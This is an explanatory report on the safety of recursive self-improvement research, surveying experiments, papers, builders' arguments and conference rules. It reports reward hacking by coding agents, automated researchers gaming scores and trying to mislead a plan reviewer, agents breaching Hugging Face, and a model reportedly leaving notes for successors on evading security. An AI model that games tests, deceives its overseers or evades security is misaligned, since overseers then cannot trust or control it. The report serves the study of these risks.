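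The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during this run. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

This single experiment gives some support to the idea that the methods are neutral, since the loop that improved coding also produced a partial solution to a safety problem. But the loop ranked the fake solution above the real one. The experiment also exposes a weakness in treating safety as ordinary reliability engineering. A bug in normal software doesn't depend on the test meant to catch it, whereas a loop that tries many edits and keeps the ones that pass will tend to collect the faults that the test misses.

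### Results where safety held or improved

The AIDE² run is the best counterexample, because reward hacking fell even though the loop never selected for a reduction. The final agent's reward hacking rate was also below the 39% rate of the agent that engineers developed by hand. Srikanth and colleagues gave the agents one score to work with and used a second, hidden score to decide which rewrites to keep, so a rewrite that only exploited the visible score would have gained little.

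The final agent's code also contains a reminder that a hidden test will decide the grade and that general solutions are better. When the system found that a scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, it repaired the script instead of exploiting the flaw.

The evidence is still limited because the comparison used only 38 test cases, so the fall from 55% to 32% amounts to nine cases. The researchers also don't know which rewrites caused the fall. The rate measures only one kind of bad behaviour, which a hidden score naturally discourages. But a hidden test of programming ability, for example, gives an agent no reason to keep refusing to write malware.

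In *SAHOO*, another paper for the ICLR workshop, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) put safety checks inside the loop. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, improve its work on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. The checks measured how far the output had drifted from its original meaning and style, whether it broke rules such as not making things up, and whether a new round had undone earlier gains. The loop stopped if drift or the risk of losing earlier gains passed a set limit, or if the output broke every rule.

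Scores rose by 18.3% on programming and 16.8% on mathematics, and the checks found no rule violations in either. On questions that test truthfulness, the score rose by only 3.8%, and the checks found 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. The difference makes sense because a computer can check whether code is valid much more easily than it can recognize a plausible falsehood.

Sahoo and colleagues compare the first and last versions of the work, rather than loops with and without the checks, so their results can't show what the checks prevented. The paper also contradicts itself, reporting in one place that 91.5% of the tasks stopped improving before the 20-round limit and in another that 72.5% had not stopped by then. The study shows that a team can run such checks during self-improvement, but provides little evidence about how much they help.

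Some commercial developers already do this kind of work because reward hacking harms their products. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes coding agents that looked up published fixes instead of working out their own. The developers responded by adding training data about alignment and removing leaked solutions from the practice tasks. Before training began, they also searched for ways the agents could cheat, and they audited the agents throughout training.

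This is good evidence for the reliability version of the argument, because a capability team did safety work as part of its normal job without having to be persuaded that AI might be catastrophic. But the team has an incentive to fix only the faults that make the product worse. A coding model that no longer refuses to write malware will repair just as much ordinary software as before, so the same team could overlook that change without hurting its results.

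### What the builders of a loop have to do themselves

These experiments support the conclusion that someone has to measure safety inside the loop while it runs. They don't show that every capability researcher has to do safety research, as critics of the separability argument might want to conclude. Designing a good safety test is research, but running an existing one is closer to routine work, and Shao and colleagues did much of their study with tests that other people had written.

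Routine tests need not use many resources either. The AIDE² team could have tested only the seven rewrites it kept, less than one test a day over eight days. The Darwin Gödel Machine would need more tests because it keeps nearly every agent that still works, but its team could limit testing to the agents the system selects to produce new versions.

The reward-hacking research shows how this can work. Zhao and Srikanth helped write the paper on reward hacking, and their company then used the same kind of test on AIDE². Applying the test to a new system took much less work than inventing it.

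Specialists can also build protections outside the loop. Chen and colleagues describe an argument that an agent with enough access to its own running code could change any control there, so the control has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest having a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can stop the rest. One group could build such a control and many others could use it. It could keep an agent off the internet, for example, but it would do little to preserve the agent's judgement about which requests to refuse.

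The study by Shao and colleagues is partial evidence that safety can be handled separately from capability work. They found safety problems in models built by other people, who did not have to become safety researchers. But they tested the models after release, which they could do because the models were public. Before the tests, anyone could have used the models without knowing that they had become less safe. For a small research model, this delay probably does little harm.

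The same arrangement would be much riskier at a frontier lab, where a model may have helped build its successor before outsiders get access to it. The lab's own staff would have to run the tests or give outside specialists access while the self-improvement loop is still running.

Some safety tasks therefore stay with the builders wherever they work. They choose what the score rewards, and only they can keep a test hidden from the agent. They also have to save earlier versions, because without them no one can find out when a safeguard failed. A researcher who does these things can reasonably leave the rest to specialists, but publishing a loop that measures only capability makes the specialists' job harder.

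Postponing safety is most reasonable for a short, isolated experiment that the team will throw away. It becomes harder to defend as kept edits accumulate, or once other people build on the code. Zhang and colleagues released their code publicly. They promised default protections and advised against running the system without isolation, which helps, but they can't make later users follow that advice.

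### Whether specialists are doing the work

Even if it is sensible to separate safety from capability work, the arrangement fails if nobody does the safety work. A survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues suggests that too few people do, since theory, limits and safety together account for less than 5% of the papers. Chen and colleagues describe the field's most underpopulated niche as "governance-grade measurement", meaning evidence, which outsiders could audit, of what a training loop is and is not improving. They found "essentially no technical literature" on it, although any agreement to slow down self-improvement would depend on such evidence.

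The field is also growing so fast that safety work would have to grow just as fast to keep its share. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counts preprints that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. There were 16 in the first half of 2026, 51 in September and 55 in the first 17 days of October.

Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that the share of papers on safety has been shrinking. Of the papers in their category for theory, limits and safety, 57% appeared in 2026, compared with 74% of all the papers. The category therefore made up about 8% of the papers from 2024 and 2025, and less than 4% of those from 2026. These figures may exaggerate the decline, because Chen and colleagues ran extra searches that favoured recent papers and did not look for safety work in particular.

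Their classification has other limits. Only one person checked it, and about one in seven of the papers from the extra searches had little to do with the subject. The count may also miss general AI safety research that doesn't mention self-improvement, including some of the tests that Shao and colleagues relied on. Specialists seem to be producing tests of whether a model behaves safely, but there is much less work on how to apply those tests to a system that keeps changing, or on how to prove the results to an outsider.

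Similarly, only a handful of the 110 titles in the *Accepted Papers* list of the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement concern safety.

Chen and colleagues offer several hypotheses for the imbalance. Research on code and mathematics is quick to publish because a computer can check the answers. Work on theory and governance does not appear on leaderboards or in companies' product plans. Researchers also crowd into a topic once someone has shown an easy method to follow.

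If these explanations are right, safety work won't catch up simply because the field matures. Each method paper that leaves safety to specialists gives them more work without increasing their number. Funders and employers could change this by paying for more specialists. Until they do, when researchers rely on the separability argument, there will often be no specialist available to do the safety work they leave.

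## The view that careful researchers should build self-improving AI

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, builds self-improving AI even though he considers it dangerous. He co-authored the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and in 2024 he joined Yoshua Bengio and others in a *Science* article that called on humanity to prioritize AI safety. He then co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million within a few months. The company is trying to build self-improving AI, which Bengio wants to ban. According to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, the company's chief executive, Richard Socher, says that in true RSI the AI comes up with ideas, carries them out and checks the results by itself.

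Clune gives three reasons for his choice. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence outweigh the risks. He believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. And he thinks the methods of self-improvement can themselves make AI safer.

Large benefits would be a reason for somebody to build the technology eventually, but Clune needs the claims about inevitability and safety to explain why he should help build it now.

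### The benefits and the cost of waiting

Clune hopes superintelligence could cure all diseases, provide almost free personal education, and meet people's needs without destroying ecosystems. He writes about parents losing children to leukaemia. If he is right about what the technology can do, waiting to build it would also harm people.

But he doesn't estimate how likely the benefits or a catastrophe are, so readers can't check whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Even if the benefits would be very large, a delay can be worthwhile. Suppose superintelligence would do the same amount of good every year for the next 100 years, and a catastrophe would mean losing all of it. Starting a year late loses 1% of the total, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point, even without counting anyone the catastrophe would kill.

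This calculation gives equal weight to people alive today and people alive in 80 years. Someone who cares mainly about those now alive could reasonably accept more risk to move faster, because a child with leukaemia can't wait for a safer version. Clune would also be right to hurry if a delay didn't reduce the risk.

The cures might come later than superintelligence. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) quotes Anthropic's point, from its June essay, that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Recursive also plans to automate AI research before other sciences, so people would face the risks of self-improvement before they got most of the benefits.

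### Whether someone will build it anyway

Clune asserts without argument that self-improving AI is inevitable, but the claim is easy to believe in late 2026. Conitzer lists three other start-ups in the field, and the frontier labs are automating their own research, so the work would continue even if Clune stopped.

Even if self-improving AI is inevitable in the long run, it could still be avoidable for years. Clune told Der Spiegel that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five, as Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*. His estimate leaves an even chance that it will take longer than five years. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments before meeting at Asilomar in 1975, then resumed most of them under new safety rules. The pause gave them time to decide on precautions, though it didn't stop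 the technology.

Believing that self-improving AI is inevitable can also help make it happen. Suppose five companies would each stop if they expected the other four to stop. As long as each expects the others to continue, all five continue, and afterwards it looks as if nobody could have prevented it. Investors and new recruits may reason the same way.

Recursive's own publicity weakens the argument that one more company changes nothing. In Amazon's announcement of a deal for computing power, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026), Socher says the company can now work "at a scale very few teams in the world are capable of". If so, adding or removing one team could affect how soon self-improving AI arrives.

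In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event about recursive self-improvement run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. One framing of the problem there was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. Some participants objected to the comparison, which fails if builders expect to lose control of what they build, because building it first is then worth very little.

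### Whether another careful builder lowers the risk

A careful lab that joins the race to build self-improving AI may not make the outcome safer, even if someone is certain to build it. Suppose a careless lab has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it succeeds first, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful lab enters the race and has a 30% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. But if the competition makes both labs less careful, adding four percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 21%.

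In this example, the careful lab does more harm than good if its arrival adds more than three points. Clune doesn't discuss this effect. His argument would be stronger if Recursive shared its safety methods with competitors, because those methods could then reduce the risk even if another company won.

Anthropic's history shows how hard it is to measure a careful builder's effect. The company has warned about the dangers of AI for years and has also become a leader in automating AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses it of "driving the race". The institute notes that Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause unsafe development in 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that people should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

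The broken promise is good evidence that competition can weaken a careful company's commitments. But the institute is campaigning against Anthropic, and its claim that experts agree RSI will rapidly create uncontrollable systems goes beyond the evidence from surveys and interviews. Nobody can observe what the other labs would have done without Anthropic. Anthropic may have sped them up, but it has also published safety research they can use and let METR study its progress.

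OpenAI defends building on somewhat different grounds. *Hello World*, a post that introduces the company's alignment blog, calls the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and argues that safety experiments can help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. This argument can apply to a lab that is no more careful than the rest, but only if the lab publishes what it learns, including results that would support slowing down.

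### What Recursive has promised

Clune writes that Recursive will prioritize safety and alignment, and expand that work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. On its home page, the company promises to prioritize safety throughout and to reduce risks while maximizing benefits. In the Amazon announcement, Recursive says its AI runs experiments on "how to safely improve itself".

These promises sound sincere, but an outsider can't tell whether the company is keeping them. The promises don't include a test that the AI must pass, a result that would make the company stop, or a role for an outside inspector. According to Schlak, the founders have also said little about how they are proceeding.

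Recursive's first results were about capability. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports records on three public tests. In one, competitors race to train a small language model to a fixed standard, and Recursive's system cut the record time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. The company says such tests suit automated research partly because it can protect their scoring against reward hacking. It also released some of the system's output for others to inspect. Both precautions are useful, but none of the three tests measures whether a system is safe.

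People who want firmer conditions disagree about what those conditions should be. At the FAR.AI event, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the group disagreed because its members were imagining very different outcomes. Recursive could hardly meet all of their conditions, but it could publish its own list.

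### Using the methods to find faults

Clune's claim that self-improvement methods can make AI safer is the easiest of the three to check. One of his examples is Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that Tim Rocktäschel worked on before he co-founded Recursive. One language model repeatedly writes and revises prompts meant to make another model misbehave, and the method keeps a varied collection of the prompts that work. Developers can then train the second model to resist them.

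Rainbow Teaming uses the same kind of open-ended search that Clune uses to improve agents, so it supports his view that this kind of search can help with safety. But Rainbow Teaming searches for adversarial prompts and doesn't require an AI that designs its successor, so someone could welcome the method and still want Recursive to stop.

Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to make other models safer, is a harder test of this view. In the company's earlier experiment, agents far outperformed two people at training a strong model under a weak one's supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports that one of the agents' best methods gained half a point in Anthropic's production training, a difference that could be chance. On mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often correct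 and used this to score well without solving the supervision problem.

A larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- complying with harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards
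- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deceiving people under pressure
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote up a method, and used it to train the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests, whose questions the agents never saw.

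The researchers scored a method on each test by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

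For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that no agent had worked on. This is better evidence than a rising score alone, because the agents could not tailor their methods to that test. The methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times as large.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas. Each had up to eight hours, and together they proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

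The comparison favored the agents. The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' winning idea was the best of about 150 attempts. For three of the faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, so the agents had only a low score to beat. The study shows that agents can test many ideas cheaply, but they may not be better researchers than people.

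In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early Opus scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model thus helped align a stronger one, which a safe form of RSI would need. But the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix.

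The researchers also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it for cheating, so the true rate may be higher.

### Faults that nobody can measure

All of this requires a test for the fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is new or very rare. Other faults may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each experiment much slower. The three researchers worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

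Clune's argument has a serious problem. Self-improvement methods can make AI safer in some ways and still increase the overall danger if they raise its capabilities faster than they improve its safety. The study measured progress on safety but didn't compare it with the rate at which capabilities grew.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated safety research could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, so people have to judge whether an argument is convincing. If AI makes mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, developers could be confident that the next model is safe when it isn't.

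Checking the work many times helps only if the checks fail in different ways. Suppose nine studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than 1 in 1,000. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, the chance that all nine are wrong is 10%. Studies done by nine copies of one AI model are likely to share assumptions.

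Conitzer goes further and calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did, so they would have to get it right without its help. He accepts that some automation is useful, but thinks relying on it to keep RSI safe would be a "Hail Mary". His objection doesn't apply to the August study, in which people chose the faults and the tests.

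### Improving AI together with people

Weston and Foerster, who wrote their paper at Meta's research lab FAIR, share Clune's ambition but propose a different method. In "co-improvement", people build the first system and then work with it on each later one, rather than leaving the AI to improve itself. Developers would train the AI specifically to help people choose problems, design experiments and work out why some fail.

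Weston and Foerster expect research to go faster if people and AI work together, because AI isn't ready to do research alone and the two are good at different things. Past breakthroughs often needed new data as well as new methods, and researchers tried many approaches that failed before finding them. AI became much better at coding once developers deliberately worked on that skill. Weston and Foerster think AI would improve at research collaboration in the same way if developers built tests for it.

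Weston and Foerster expect self-improvement to be safer if people take part in every round and can change its direction. An autonomous system that set out to "solve AI" might succeed in a way that ignored what people need. They also hope that AI could help people find flaws in its design, or become so good at theory that it could help prove a system safe. They want this work to happen now, before developers fully deploy such systems.

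The paper contains arguments but no experiments, and later evidence on speed is mixed. In the August study, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But agents failed at the open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave them. People probably contribute most to work that no test can score, which is also where Bowkis and colleagues think errors are hardest to notice.

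Co-improvement may also be hard to sustain, because competitors could go faster by leaving people out. People who stay involved may stop exercising judgement. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who is unlikely to overrule an opaque program that has labelled the defendant "high-risk".

Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making, including in science. But they also write that success would produce a superintelligence that could improve itself, as in the approach they criticize, and might no longer need people's help. The advantage is that people would have had more opportunities to guide it by then. Human involvement would satisfy Bengio during the early rounds, but he would object again if the system went on to improve itself alone.

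### Builders who reject the risk argument

Some builders don't accept that the danger is as serious as Clune thinks. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate all work, made this case in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that current training methods would give a superintelligence alien preferences, and that the superintelligence would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

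Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nobody can test this theory on today's AI. When a model is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training taught it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to reasoning that a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list bad behaviour by models, including one that regularly cheated on coding tasks and another that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these faults are rare and recognizably human.

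A reader of the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that preferences can be dangerous without being alien, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be a threat. This is a good reply, because an AI that resembled Hitler would be dangerous even though its preferences were recognizably human. Another reader argued that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems. That may be true, but supporters of the theory still have to say what evidence would count against it.

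Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can act only on genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They conclude that developers largely get what they train for. Their objection to the comparison is reasonable, but experiments on self-improving agents count against their conclusion. A coding agent studied by Shao and colleagues became much more willing to write harmful code after saving notes on ordinary software repairs, although nobody had trained it to do so.

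The essay's best argument is that developers can make AI safer through trial and error, as engineers did with cars and aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail because people can test their ideas only while AI is weak, and the ideas must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages between weak AI and AI that strong. They compare an AI at one of these stages to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world.

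Events since the essay fit parts of both views. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people survived the failure and could learn from it, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But according to Schlak, nobody discovered the breach for several days. He also cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an OpenAI model left notes on how later versions could get around internal security. If the report is accurate, developers may have to find faults that one model is trying to pass on to the next.

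Trial and error also takes time, and RSI could shorten the stages that Barnett and colleagues rely on. They attribute the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 to OpenAI releasing models, observing problems and fixing them in later versions. A company that lets AI build several generations in a row would have to do the same between generations, even if its founders think the book is wrong about extinction.

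## How workshops and conferences handle the disagreement

Conference organizers must decide which topics to include, who speaks and what authors must disclose while researchers still disagree about the safety of self-improvement. The documents of the ICLR 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement (RSI) show how its organizers and the conference made these choices.

### The organizers and their submission rules

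The workshop took place in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. According to Foom, the organizers predicted in their proposal that more than 500 people would attend. That forecast was plausible, since the organizers accepted 110 papers, and a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on time series drew over 500 participants with 99 submissions, by its own organizers' account on ICLR's site.

The site of the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement names nine "organizers & executors", six of whom have company affiliations: Anuttacon, ByteDance, Google DeepMind, Scale, Tencent and Meta. Another organizer is Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose theoretical Gödel machine inspired the Darwin Gödel Machine. ICLR's own list has eight organizers, the most it allows in a proposal, and includes Vikas Chandra of Meta but not Levi Li of Tencent.

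Tencent and Meta also sponsored the workshop. Companies often sponsor machine learning events, and nothing in the published documents suggests that these two influenced the programme. But a company that could use better self-improvement methods has little reason to ask for a debate about whether anyone should develop them.

Authors had to disclose all funding sources. They could not submit papers written by AI, but they could present systems or experiments that AI had produced if they disclosed this. The published rules required no disclosures about safety, such as whether a system could cause harm or whether its authors had tested for it.

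### Five lenses and six

In the workshop abstract on ICLR's site, the organizers sort contributions under five "lenses": what changes inside the system, when it changes, what drives the change, where the system operates, and what evidence shows that it improved. On the workshop's own site, they list six. Five closely match those in the abstract, and the other is "alignment, security, and safety".

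The dates don't establish whether the organizers added safety because of Foom's questions. The science journalist Mordechai Rorvig posted Foom's article on 30 January 2026, and the version with six lenses was online by June. The organizers may have added the safety lens in between, since Zhuge had agreed that the emphasis could be clearer. Or it may have been on the site from the start, since one lens in six would still fit Foom's report that safety got little mention there. The ICLR abstract could be the older text, because the organizers had to send a summary with their proposal by 10 October 2025.

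If they did add the lens in response to Foom, they did so too late to change much of the research. ICLR suggested 30 January as the submission date for its workshops, the same day Rorvig posted the article. An author could still have described a finished paper differently, but would hardly have had time to run a new safety experiment.

The sixth lens makes a practical difference, even though the shorter abstract raises the question of how to govern self-improvement loops. In that abstract, the organizers write that they care about "loops that actually get better" and can show it. Suppose an agent's programming score rises while it becomes more willing to write malware. A paper about the agent could address the other five lenses without mentioning the malware, because the evidence of improvement would be genuine. With the sixth lens, someone would at least have a reason to ask about changes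 like this.

### What the speakers and papers covered

ICLR's programme lists five invited talks, by Louis Kirsch, Chelsea Finn, Bing Liu, Sergey Levine and Jeff Clune. The talks are numbered but have no descriptive titles or abstracts, so the programme doesn't show whether anyone discussed safety. Clune was well placed to discuss it, having co-written a 2020 paper on open questions in making open-ended AI safe. He cites that paper in his essay on why he works on self-improving AI.

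The workshop's site lists eight "speakers and panelists", but only Clune and Finn clearly appear among ICLR's five invited speakers. The site lists Bang Liu and ICLR lists Bing Liu, so one of the names may be a misprint. The others may have joined the panel, but the site doesn't give the panel's topic.

Two of the 110 paper titles listed for the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement mention a danger of self-improving systems or a safeguard against one. The papers are *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* and *SAHOO*, which puts safety checks inside a self-improvement loop. This is a narrow count because it considers only titles.

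A wider count adds five titles about the safety of AI models in general, for a total of seven papers, or 6.4%. One concerns social bias in image generators, and three concern unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data. The fifth, *TamperBench*, is a set of tests of whether a model's safeguards survive retraining and deliberate tampering.

Some of these choices are debatable. *TamperBench* arguably belongs in the narrow count, since many self-improving systems retrain themselves. The unlearning papers might not belong in either count, because people also use unlearning to protect privacy or remove copyrighted text.

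A paper can also be relevant without mentioning safety or self-improvement in its title. One example is *Contextual Drag*, one of only four papers that the organizers chose for a talk. Zhu (2026), in *Contextual Drag accepted as an Oral Presentation*, describes experiments with 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Models performed 10 to 20% worse when they could read their own failed attempts, because they repeated similar errors. Some models got steadily worse as they revised their own work.

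Whether this counts as safety research depends on the definition of safety. The organizers' safety lens includes regression risk, which covers a model that gets worse with each revision. But someone who worries about losing control of AI might not count it, since a model that reasons badly doesn't obviously lead to that.

An anonymous set of notes, Stash's *RSI's failure modes are getting characterized*, lists ten workshop papers on how self-improvement breaks down, including both papers in the narrow count. Adding the other eight to the wide count gives 15 papers, or about 14%. That figure is probably too high, because some of the papers report only that an elaborate method did no better than a simple one. The notes still suggest that more authors studied failures than the titles show.

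None of the seven papers in the wide count got a talk or a "spotlight", a distinction the organizers gave to 21 papers. This is weak evidence that the organizers undervalued safety, because picking the 25 featured papers at random would have left out all seven about 16% of the time.

A count of accepted papers also can't show why there were so few. Accepting two of three submissions on the safety of self-improvement would mean that the organizers were welcoming but few authors were interested, while accepting two of 30 would mean that the organizers were the obstacle. The organizers could settle this by publishing the number of submissions under each lens.

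The programme included work close to what the critics fear. ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) featured *PostTrainBench*, which tests whether agents can automate the later stages of training a language model. Frontier labs mean this kind of automation when they discuss RSI. ICLR's *Oral Session I* (2026) paired *Contextual Drag* with a paper on agents that develop themselves without outside data. The organizers therefore could not have justified the small place of safety by saying that all the work presented was harmless.

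### How ICLR selects workshops

ICLR promised workshop decisions by 1 December 2025, about two months before Foom's article appeared. Reviewers assessed each proposal in writing, and four workshop chairs made the final choice. They had to reject some proposals because the venue had a limited number of rooms.

ICLR gave the reviewers ten criteria, none of which concerned safety or ethics. The criteria included the importance and excitement of the topic, the quality of the speakers, the time for discussion, opportunities for under-represented researchers, and how the workshop differed from earlier ones. Organizers also had to explain which problems they wanted to solve and why these were important, but they did not have to discuss the risks of solving them.

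ICLR expected diversity among workshop organizers and speakers, including "diversity of viewpoint and thinking" about the workshop's subject, and asked organizers to explain how they had provided it. Under this criterion, a reviewer could have asked the RSI organizers to invite someone who thinks the research should stop. But organizers could also satisfy it by inviting people who disagree about the best way to build a self-improving agent.

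ICLR's firm requirements were about how workshops were run. It could cancel an accepted workshop if the organizers told authors their decisions after 1 March, gave contributed papers too little visibility or put themselves on the programme as speakers. The guidance also has detailed conflict-of-interest rules to prevent people from favouring colleagues, but they don't cover the interest that a sponsor or an organizer's employer might have in the research itself.

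ICLR could best consider the risks of RSI research when it was selecting workshops, because it was judging the topic as a whole. After it accepted the topic, reviewers considered each paper separately.

### Ethics codes, reviews and impact statements

ICLR's code of ethics applied to the workshop. It covers workshop organizers, speakers, sponsors and attendees as well as authors, and ICLR expects all of them to acknowledge it. It also covers "non-archival" papers, which do not enter any official proceedings. For example, another ICLR 2026 workshop, P-AGI, which is about science and society after AGI, accepts only non-archival papers but requires every author to follow the code (*Call For Papers*, 2026).

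Authors at the RSI workshop had the same duty because both of its tracks were non-archival. But ICLR describes the code as a set of principles that should not be treated as prescriptive, and encourages readers to reflect on the wider impact of their work. Clune has reflected on the impact of self-improving AI and decided to build it, while Krueger has concluded that nobody should, so both could sincerely claim to follow the code.

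ICLR has also run ethics reviews, in which specialists examine individual papers submitted to the main conference. For the 2023 conference, ICLR prioritized papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, since weaker ones would probably be rejected anyway. In all but five cases, the conference either accepted the paper after its authors clarified something or rejected it for technical reasons. This kind of review is a sensible way to find a dataset that violates someone's privacy. It would do little about RSI even if ICLR extended it to workshops, because a reviewer reading one paper on agent memory would rarely find anything to object to.

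In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement about the work's broader impact, including possible harm. It replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors now say whether their paper discusses the harm the work might do to society, and answer many other questions about methods and data. If a question doesn't apply, they can explain why. The checklist draws on the NeurIPS code of ethics, which sets out the practices that authors and committee members must adopt.

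The checklist takes less time than the statement, and a reviewer can check a specific answer more easily than a page of speculation. But NeurIPS wrote the checklist for papers submitted to the conference itself, while workshop organizers generally set their own requirements. NeurIPS's rules also did not apply to an ICLR event.

Even the NeurIPS checklist would miss much of the concern about recursive self-improvement. Its guidance tells authors to mention any direct path from their work to a harmful use, for example that a better image generator could be used to make deepfakes. They don't have to mention that a general method for training neural networks would also help people make deepfakes faster. This exemption is reasonable, since otherwise nearly every paper would have to list every misuse of AI. But most self-improvement methods are also general, and critics worry that these methods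 will speed up AI progress.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still uses impact statements. In its 2026 rules, ICML tells authors to use the statement to address issues such as the use of copyrighted training data, and makes them responsible for complying with the EU's AI Act. ICML has also given authors a standard sentence for ordinary papers, which says that their work may have many social consequences but none that needs special mention. Authors can use this sentence without having thought about the consequences of their work.

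All these procedures have trouble with harm that builds up across many papers. Suppose each of the 110 workshop papers speeds up the development of self-improving systems by 0.5%. Every author could honestly say that their paper makes no important difference to the risk, but if the gains multiply, development becomes about 73% faster (1.005¹¹⁰ ≈ 1.73). The 0.5% figure is invented, and many of the papers will have no effect at all. The calculation only shows why honest statements about the small effect of each paper are not enough to judge the field as a whole.

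### Asilomar and Beijing

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a meeting at Asilomar, the conference centre in California where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The participants drafted principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Principle 22, which addresses RSI directly, requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could quickly increase their quality or number.

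The principle is much stronger than anything in ICLR's rules for workshops, but it doesn't specify the measures or who should impose them. It also applies only to self-improvement that could lead to rapid growth. Zhuge could accept it and still hold that an early-stage system cannot grow that rapidly.

A group of Chinese and Western scientists went further in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". This red line also covers creating new AI systems with similar or greater abilities.

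How much this red line would forbid depends on what people have to approve. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its agents for 80 rounds. If starting the run counts as enough approval, its builders respected the line, and so would almost anyone who starts a self-improvement loop. If a person has to approve and help with each change, the system crossed the line in its first few rounds, and many small academic experiments would cross it too. Requiring approval and help for each change is far too strict for an agent that edits its own prompts in isolation, but requiring approval only at the start is too weak for an AI that designs its successor.

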